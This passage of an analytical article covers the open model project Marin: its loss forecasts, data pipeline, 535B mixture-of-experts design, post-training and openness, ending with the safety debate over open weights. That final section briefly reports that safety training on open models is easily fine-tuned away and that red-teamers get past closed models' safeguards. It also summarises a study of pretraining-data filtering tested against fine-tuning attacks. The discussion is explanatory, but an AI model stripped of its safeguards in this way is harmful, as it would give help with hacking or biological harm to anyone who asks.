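The recipe also had to set the learning rate for runs that nobody had tried. Delphi uses Adam with Hyperball and multiplies the learning rate by (T₀/T)^0.3 as the number of training tokens T grows beyond a reference value T₀ of 2.5 billion. For 600 billion tokens, this reduces the rate to about a fifth.

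The largest Delphi model has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens. Training took 10²³ operations, 300 times as many as the runs used for the forecast, and the loss came within 0.2% of the preregistered prediction. This is a strong result, but the conditions were favourable because the data and recipe stayed the same throughout. The forecast also depended on having enough small runs. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* applies the approach to a later stage of training, where forecasts get worse without the largest of the small runs and the fit eventually fails as more are removed.

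Benchmark scores are harder to predict because small models mostly score near chance. On a multiple-choice exam, a model's accuracy can stay at that level while the probability it gives to the right answers rises steadily. Marin therefore predicts that probability from compute, then converts it into accuracy with an S-shaped curve fitted to other models.

### How much a 1% error is worth

In spring 2026, Marin used the method on a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active, trained on a trillion tokens of text. Backlist's *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (2026), which reproduces a post by Liang, gives the forecast loss as 2.252. The final loss was lower by less than 1%, which puts it between about 2.23 and 2.25. The run had no loss spikes.

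Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so even a 1% error in loss can correspond to a significant difference in compute. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the AI company Magic, gives a way to convert one into the other. Magic trained models with roughly 10²¹ to 10²⁴ operations and measured their loss on research papers the models had not seen. The loss was 0.463 bits per byte at 10²² operations, 0.407 at 10²³ and 0.383 at 10²⁴.

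If loss is proportional to C^(−b) between two of these points, where C is compute, then between 10²³ and 10²⁴

b = ln(0.407 / 0.383) / ln 10 ≈ 0.026

and lowering the loss by 1% takes about (1 / 0.99)^(1/0.026) ≈ 1.5 times the compute. Between 10²² and 10²³ the curve is steeper, b is 0.056, and the answer is 1.2 times. So a 1% error near 10²³ operations is worth roughly 20–50% more compute, and Delphi's 0.2% is worth 4–8%. Marin's curve will differ somewhat from Magic's.

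By this measure, Marin's forecasts are accurate enough to confirm a big improvement but not a small one. To reach the same loss, the 129B recipe needed 6.7 times less compute than Delphi's in theory, and was 3.6 times as fast in practice on Marin's TPU v4 chips. A forecast with a 1% error is accurate enough to detect a gain of that size, but not the 10% gain that Wen and colleagues measured for Muon at 1.2 billion parameters.

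### Preparing 25 trillion tokens

The 535B model needed about three times as much text as the 32B. Marin prepared it with Datakit, a pipeline described in *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026). Datakit started with 152 open datasets, which together held 18.7 billion documents and 25.25 trillion tokens. Most of the text came from a few other labs.

Many of these datasets draw on the same web crawls, so Datakit deduplicates the whole collection. This removed 2.33 billion documents, containing about 8% of the tokens. Datakit then discards any document that matches a benchmark on 13 consecutive words, which removed another 13.66 billion tokens. This check should catch a file like the one that spoiled the 32B's first cooldown, but it would miss a paraphrased or translated question.

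Next, one model sorts the documents into 40 topics and another scores their quality. Datakit divides the scores into five bands, with separate thresholds for code, prose and mathematics. Combining the topics and bands gives 200 groups of text. To decide how often to sample each group, the team trained just over 1,000 small models on different mixtures of the groups and tested them on benchmarks. A regression fitted to the results predicts how models trained on untested mixtures would perform on those benchmarks.

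This method is much more systematic than the short cooldowns Marin used for the 8B model, which tested sources one at a time. But a thousand runs is only about five for each weight in the mixture, so the regression can fit only fairly simple patterns. The method also assumes that the best mixture for a small model also works well for one with hundreds of billions of parameters. Because the team chose the mixture by benchmark performance, those benchmarks may overstate how much the data improved the model in general.

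### Designing the 535B model

Dial lists three goals for the 535B run: to train the best model Marin could by December 2026, to prove that it could train a large mixture of experts predictably, and to provide a base for later work on post-training. Marin had 768 Nvidia GB200 chips from 15 July, thanks to the Huang Foundation's gift. The schedule allowed about 25 days to prepare, 80 to train and 15 in reserve. Every week, the team asked whether spending another week speeding up the software would produce a better model than launching immediately.

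The inactive experts do no arithmetic, so the usual estimate of compute counts only the active parameters:

6 × 23 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations

The same formula gives 1.2 × 10²⁴ for the 32B model and its 6.4 trillion tokens. The 535B model has about 17 times as many parameters but took only twice the compute.

Training the 535B model takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter for the weights, gradients and optimizer state, or almost 8 TiB in total. One GPU has 185 GiB, so the team had to split the model across many GPUs, preferably within one rack, because each GPU can send data 18 times as fast within its rack as to another rack.

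The original plan was for each GPU to store a slice of every layer and collect the missing slices just before using them. *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026) reports that the largest model that would fit this way had 360 billion parameters. About 97% of them were in the experts, so most of the traffic would have been expert weights. Expert parallelism leaves each expert on its own GPU, sends the tokens there and returns the results. This let the team raise the total to 535 billion parameters without raising the number active. The team also compressed each token's representation from 6,144 numbers to 3,072 before sending it, which halved the traffic.

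The drawback is that some experts receive more tokens than others. In every layer, a rack processing 1,024 passages of 4,096 tokens, with eight experts per token, has about 33.6 million token-to-expert assignments, or an average of 524,288 for each of its 64 GPUs. Marin's software reserved a fixed amount of space for them on each GPU. If a GPU has space for 5% more assignments than average but its experts receive 10% more, about 26,000 assignments don't fit, and the software drops them.

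Marin's run dropped 3.4% of the assignments of tokens to experts. A token that loses one assignment still goes to its other experts and to the two shared ones. But if the drops were random, about a quarter of tokens would lose at least one of their eight experts in any given layer. To limit the drops, the team used a routing method that evens out the load and started with short passages, according to 虎嗅网. During the run, the team also switched to transfers whose size can vary with demand.

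The chips reached 21.5% of their theoretical peak with the fixed-space system. The batch size of 46.1 million tokens matches eleven racks, with Marin planning to use 64 of the 72 GPUs in each. If each GPU ran at 21.5% of a peak of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, those 704 GPUs would take 76 days. That fits the actual dates, from mid-August to 5 November. Open Athena had expected pretraining to last until 1 December.

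Dial kept the design close to two earlier mixtures of experts, the 129B and Snowball. Both had finished within 1% of their target loss without a spike, and that evidence would not have carried over to a very different design. The team also spent the month before launch stress-testing the hardware and looking for unexpected problems.

Under Hyperball, the embedding, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers, was surprisingly sensitive to its learning rate. A small test model seemed healthy at first, with its largest gradient spike about six times the median. Raising the embedding's learning rate by a factor of 1.2 made the largest spike 60 times the median, and a factor of 1.4 made it 700 times. The team therefore took the embedding out of Hyperball. Before the 32B run, Marin had relied on trials that went smoothly, but this time the team pushed the settings until problems appeared.

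Another test showed that the 535B still needed the z-loss penalty from the 8B run. Hyperball fixes the size of the output layer, but the scaling layer just before it could keep growing, and without the penalty the loss diverged in long runs.

### Whether the 535B forecast was a fair test

Before the main run, Marin trained four models with 1.6 to 27.7 billion parameters, using about 1% of the main run's compute. It then published a predicted loss on the Paloma test texts in issue 8435. In early September, Hall reported that training was in line with the predictions.

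Open Athena's announcement described the forecast as a lower bound on performance because the team planned to improve the model during the run. The team later changed the data mixture twice and lengthened the passages from about 4,000 tokens to 16,000 and then 65,000.

Paloma loss is measured on the same text for every model, whereas training loss also depends on how predictable the training data is. Snowball's training loss, for instance, isn't comparable with the 129B's, because Snowball trained on more code. Even so, the changes make the final Paloma loss a poor test of the original scaling law. If the model beats the forecast, the new data may have helped, or the forecast may have been too pessimistic. A miss would also be ambiguous, because more code and agentic data could make the model more useful but worse at predicting Paloma's ordinary prose.

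A cleaner test would compare the 535B model with the small runs at the same stage of training, before the data first changed. Marin could also repeat the small runs with the new mixture and publish a revised forecast. Training a second 535B model on the original recipe would settle the question, but it would double the cost. The Delphi result is better evidence for the forecasting method, even though that model was much smaller.

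### Snowball and post-training

A low loss doesn't make a model a good assistant, as Marin had learned from the 8B. Snowball, which uses about 2 billion of its parameters for each token, was Marin's first serious attempt at post-training. Its base model was trained on 10 trillion tokens and beat the 32B on the 32B's set of tests, with a tenth of the compute. The architecture, optimizer and data had all changed, so it's unclear from this comparison which change mattered most.

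Feuer describes four post-training techniques. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has the model try problems and rewards answers that pass a program's check, such as code that passes its tests. Final-token preference optimization changes which next token the model prefers at chosen points in a text, and model merging combines the parameters of several models.

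With some help from outside researchers, the team made more than 100 post-trained versions. Most of the versions it used as a base for later ones were worse than their predecessors on at least one benchmark. The version released in October 2026 has 14 models in its family tree, connected by 15 training or merging steps. Feuer promised a full technical report for November.

Across Marin's chosen benchmarks, Snowball had a mean rank of 8.13 among similar models, against 8.93 for GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model. Lower is better, but the gap of 0.80 is far below the critical difference of 4.14, the smallest gap that would be statistically significant. Snowball could therefore be slightly better than GPT-OSS or noticeably worse. Marin calls it "GPT-OSS-level", which is reasonable if "level" is read loosely. A separate ranking that adjusts for training compute puts Snowball first, but its lead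 over the next model isn't significant either, and Feuer calls the method immature.

The team estimates that Snowball is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. OpenAI released GPT-OSS in August 2025, almost fifteen months before Snowball, so a model that only matches GPT-OSS should fall at the upper end of that range.

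## How open Marin is, and what its openness achieves

Snowball trails its rivals by nine months or more, so people who just want to use a model have little reason to choose it. Marin is valuable mostly for what other researchers can learn from it.

### The case for opening everything

In an interview with Air Street Press in autumn 2024, about half a year before Marin's public launch, Liang argued that a high score is weak evidence of ability if the model saw the exam questions during training. Outsiders can't easily check for this unless they know the training data. Liang had co-written a study that found only nine of 30 major language models came with enough information to judge whether their scores were meaningful.

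Marin disclosed that GSM8K test questions had mistakenly got into the data for the 32B model's first cooldown. Outsiders would have struggled to trace this mistake if Marin had released the model's weights but kept its data private.

Access to the original training data also helps people who adapt a model. Further training on new text tends to erase some of what the model learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Developers who have the original data can mix some of it with the new text to reduce this loss.

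Liang cites Linux against Microsoft and Wikipedia against Encyclopaedia Britannica as evidence that public collaboration can beat a closed competitor. The comparison suits Marin's code and small experiments better than its big runs. A Linux volunteer can test a fix on a laptop, and a Wikipedia editor needs only a browser, but testing a change to the 535B recipe at full scale would take about another 1.7 million GPU-hours. Marin's scaling laws reduce this problem because an outsider with a few GPUs can test an idea on small models and use the laws to estimate whether it would help a large one.

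James Landay, who directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), calls the release of weights alone "open distribution". In HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), he argues that downloading a model lets people run it but not find out why it behaves as it does. For example, a researcher needs the training text to study how it shaped a model's cultural assumptions. Landay would also require a real way for outsiders to contribute. Most developers fall well short of this standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

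When researchers share their data, code and a scored task, anyone can rerun the best existing result and try to beat it. In *The World Is Something We Make*, Recht (2026) credits this practice with much of machine learning's progress, from digit recognition at Bell Labs in the 1960s to protein structure prediction. Companies broke with it when they stopped disclosing the training data for their large language models.

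Recht expects that if researchers had an open model as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, they would learn within months to train it 1,000 times more efficiently. This seems far too optimistic. By comparison, Marin's move from the Delphi recipe to the 129B recipe cut compute by a factor of 6.7 in theory.

Recht more convincingly names compute as the hardest thing for open projects to get, and proposes pooling idle machines. But training a large model requires chips to communicate constantly. Marin had to design the 535B model around the slower links between neighbouring racks, and links between machines in different cities would be much slower still.

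### What researchers have done with fully open models

The best evidence that a full release lets others rebuild a model comes from Olmo. In *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText*, Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues (2026) trained Olmo 3 7B again from scratch on Google's TPUs, with different software from the original GPU run. They repeated both pretraining and midtraining, and matched the original's loss curve and its results on held-out tests. They could not have done this with the weights alone. The test was not fully independent, because the co-authors included staff from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which developed Olmo.

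Rebuilding a Marin model exactly would be harder. Marin publishes the code that downloads and processes its data but doesn't republish other people's datasets. Held explains that this leaves the original creators in control, so if they withdraw a document, anyone who runs the pipeline later will train without it. Stack v3, a large collection of code from Hugging Face, shrinks slightly whenever programmers ask for their work to be removed. These removals should rarely affect a new model's quality, but they prevent it from being identical to the original.

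Access to data also makes new kinds of study possible, such as those that count how often names occur in the pretraining text. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) cites work by Yuan He, formerly of Oxford, on how the frequency of the names in a fact leads models to treat logically equivalent facts differently.

The economic argument for publishing failed experiments is that they use much of the compute spent on developing a model. Ai2 estimates that in some cases 82% of a training effort goes into exploration rather than the final model. A second lab that could reuse all that exploration would need less than a fifth of the compute. In practice it would save less, because its data, hardware and goals would differ.

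### What earlier projects opened first

Recht names Marin and Ai2 as the only two groups committed to opening everything, including the process. More groups meet the looser standard of opening weights, data and code. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) also lists EleutherAI's Pythia and Hugging Face's SmolLM.

| | Marin | Olmo (Ai2) | Pythia (EleutherAI) | LLM360 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
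| Training data | Recipe and download code; the text stays with its publishers | Yes | Yes, though hosts later took down parts of it | Yes |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Yes | Yes | 154 per model | 360 for its first model |
| Training logs | Live | With each release | Not live | With each release |
| Failures | Published during the work | Some, in technical reports | An earlier version of the suite with inconsistent settings | Some, including loss spikes |
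| Outside contribution | Open invitation; first substantial work in 2026 | Mostly staff and partner universities | A volunteer community from the start | A partnership of companies and a university |
| Largest model | 535B, 23B active | 32B | 12B | 70B |
| Latest activity | 535B pretraining ended in November 2026 | Small models in November 2026 | Suite released in 2023 | K2-V2 in 2025 |

Marin did not invent most of these practices. EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers who planned their work on a public chat server. BigScience, a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers, published live training curves for its 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM in 2022. Pythia gave researchers models of many sizes with a shared recipe and frequent checkpoints. *Introducing Olmicro* (Wiggers, 2026) credits Pythia with much of what researchers have learned about how models memorise text.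 LLM360 argued in 2023 that developers should routinely publish every checkpoint and log. Ai2 released each stage of Olmo 3, from pretraining to reasoning.

虎嗅网 says Marin's timing is new, because Marin publishes the whole process by default while a run can still fail. The preregistered forecasts are a good example, since they would be worth much less if published after the run. Open Athena calls the 535B run the largest open and live training run in history, which is plausible because BLOOM was a third of the size.

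By June 2026, people were publicly asking whether Ai2 would train another Olmo from scratch. GeekWire had reported that Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, was gone. Nathan Lambert, a leader of Olmo's post-training, had also left. In *Farewell Ai2*, published on Interconnects, Lambert referred to a "rebuild" at the institute but said it still had plenty of resources.

Ai2 is continuing the Olmo series, although it has not released a new large model since Olmo 3 in November 2025. In May 2026 Iz Beltagy, the Olmo team's research lead, listed "scaled pretraining" among the team's plans. In *Introducing Olmo-core 3*, Wiggers (2026) describes new training software that can handle mixture-of-experts models with around a trillion parameters, and calls it one of the systems behind the next generation of Olmo. On 30 November, Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* announced five fully open base models with 275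 million to 2.7 billion parameters. They show that Ai2 still pretrains models, but they are too small to show whether it will match its earlier ambitions.

### Whether anyone can contribute

Marin invites anyone who shares its vision to join, and Open Athena offers a command-line tool, mumwelt, that newcomers can use to ask questions about the project's records. But Feuer writes that Snowball, released 17 months after Marin's public launch, was the first model with substantial contributions from researchers outside Open Athena and Stanford.

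One of them, Harshit Varma of the University of California, Berkeley, developed a fine-tuning method called Plateau Dropping and applied it to Snowball. The method produced stronger terminal agents, models that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. Donghyun Lee, also at Berkeley, worked on the reinforcement-learning software and built a version of Snowball that specialises in coding. Marianna Nezhurina of the Jülich Supercomputing Centre taught the model to correct its own mistakes.

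Substantial outside help came first in post-training, which makes sense because an outsider can fine-tune a finished model with far less compute than pretraining requires, and can show that the result is better without waiting for Marin to schedule a large run. Feuer also says that very little good data for reinforcement learning is public, so outsiders have plenty to add.

All three contributors work at well-equipped research institutions. Anyone may contribute to Marin, but so far the people who have made a large difference are mostly professional researchers with access to GPUs. That is still a broader group than a private lab would include. Smaller contributions also matter, and outsiders have given advice on the 32B's loss spikes and entered the speedrun contest.

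### Donated chips and other labs' data

Marin's independence is limited in practice because most of the 25 trillion tokens in its data collection come from datasets by Ai2, Nvidia, Hugging Face and the European Union's High-Performance Language Technologies project. Marin records the licence and origin of each source and accepts a dataset only if its creator licenses it permissively or explicitly allows training.

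Using other labs' data saves Marin's ten-person team an enormous amount of work, but those labs' choices about what to keep affect Marin's models. If Ai2 stopped publishing new data, Marin would lose one of its main sources.

Marin's compute comes from Google's TPU programme and the Huang family's foundation. Google expects participants in its programme to publish their research and give feedback on the chips. Open Athena's announcement of the Huang gift mentions no conditions. The gift is consistent with Jensen Huang's existing public support for more American open models. Ai2 is in a similar situation, because Nvidia supplied $77 million of the $152 million for Ai2's new computing programme and the US National Science Foundation paid the rest.

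The public record lets outsiders look for signs of favouritism, such as a benchmark that makes one company's hardware look better than it is. But it can't replace the support of a donor who loses interest. Another lab could copy the code immediately, but it would still need chips to train models with it.

### The safety case against openness

The main safety objection to publishing a model's weights is that nobody can recall them, even if a dangerous ability comes to light later. The company behind a closed model can screen requests for help with hacking or biological weapons and shut down a user's account. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, notes that a downloaded model has no such filters, and that researchers have found it surprisingly easy to retrain a safe open model to comply with harmful requests.

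In September 2026 Anthropic applied this argument to GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, saying that it poses a major cyberattack risk because anyone can download and modify it. Anthropic sells closed models and so has a commercial interest in the argument, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) favours openness where developers can manage the risks, but also warns that openness can undermine safety if nobody can monitor misuse and respond.

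Liang rejects the idea of a trade-off and calls openness essential for safety. Open weights allow research that closed models don't, and they keep a few companies from controlling the technology. Liang also says that red-teamers, people who attack a model to find its weaknesses, routinely get past the safeguards on closed models within hours. This is a fair criticism, but the owners of closed models can fix the weaknesses afterwards. Liang said there was little compelling evidence that open models add to the risk from existing technology, and that this could change. That was a reasonable view in 2024, but it needs fresh evidence two years later because models are now much better at hacking.

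Concentrated power is the most serious danger on the other side. Landay points out that the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two of its models offline in 2026, cutting off their users. But the same episode shows why some people prefer closed models, which a government can have switched off in an emergency. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons, and proposes a well-funded research commons rather than openness at all costs.

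### Releasing weights and publishing methods

Marin's weights probably add little to the risk of misuse today, because people with bad intentions can download better models. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) counted more than 20 Chinese open-weight models ahead of the best Western ones, excluding two American models announced that week.

The weakness in this defence is that a lab that stays a year behind still reaches every fixed level of danger, a year late. If GLM-5.3 is dangerous, and Marin's models trail it by the nine to fifteen months that Snowball trails its own rivals, Marin would reach the same level between May and November 2027. Releasing a model at that level would add little danger if GLM-5.3 or its successors were still easy to get, but more if governments had since restricted them or if defenders were counting on them becoming obsolete.

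Published methods carry a different risk, because they can help someone train a new model. In theory, a group with enough chips for 10²³ operations could use the 129B recipe to get a result that would have taken 6.7 × 10²³ with Delphi's. A government limit on training compute would weaken as such recipes improved. Nobody can recall a published method either, and it can stay useful long after the models trained with it are obsolete.

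A lab with less capable models can still have a new idea, and leading companies can read Marin's experiments while publishing nothing in return. danielms (2026) argues in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* that the urgent danger is frontier labs using AI to build ever stronger AI, and that current open models are too weak to do this. (The author discloses working for a company that serves open-weight models.) On that view, Marin's weights would hardly matter, and the most harmful thing it could publish would be a method that speeds up frontier development.

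The leading labs don't disclose which methods they use, so it is unclear how much Marin's help them. They have far more compute for experiments and have probably found many of the same improvements. Universities and small companies gain more because they can't afford to run the experiments themselves. Few of them could train a frontier model even with a perfect recipe. The risk from Marin's methods therefore looks small at present, although it is harder to estimate than the risk from its weights.

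### What access to the data allows

Open data and training code can also make open models safer. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing dangerous biological knowledge from the pretraining text could keep it out of a model. They built a multi-stage filter and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data.

They then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on up to 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times better than models with safeguards added after pretraining, and the filtering did not visibly harm their other abilities. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information that someone put in its prompt, for instance through a search tool.

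This bears on the complaint that users can train away an open model's safeguards. Training a model to stop refusing is easy, but teaching it a subject it never learned takes more data and effort. The experiment required control of the pretraining data, so researchers could not have run it on a model with open weights alone.

Marin's pipeline already sorts documents by topic and removes benchmark questions, so a filter for hazardous biology would fit into it naturally. But full openness would require publishing the list of removed documents, which would show an attacker which texts to train on. Marin could instead publish the filter's design and test results and withhold the list.

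Marin has been blunt about the lack of safety work on its earlier models. The 8B assistant had no safety training, and FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, a copy of a Delphi model card, warns that the model has had no "safety alignment". Skipping this work is reasonable for weak research models. But the 535B model has trained on code and agentic data, and Marin intends to post-train it, so Marin should test its hacking ability before each release. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes one procedure. The company tests a model for dangerous abilities, asks whether defenders are ready for it, and releases it in stages because the last stage is irreversible.
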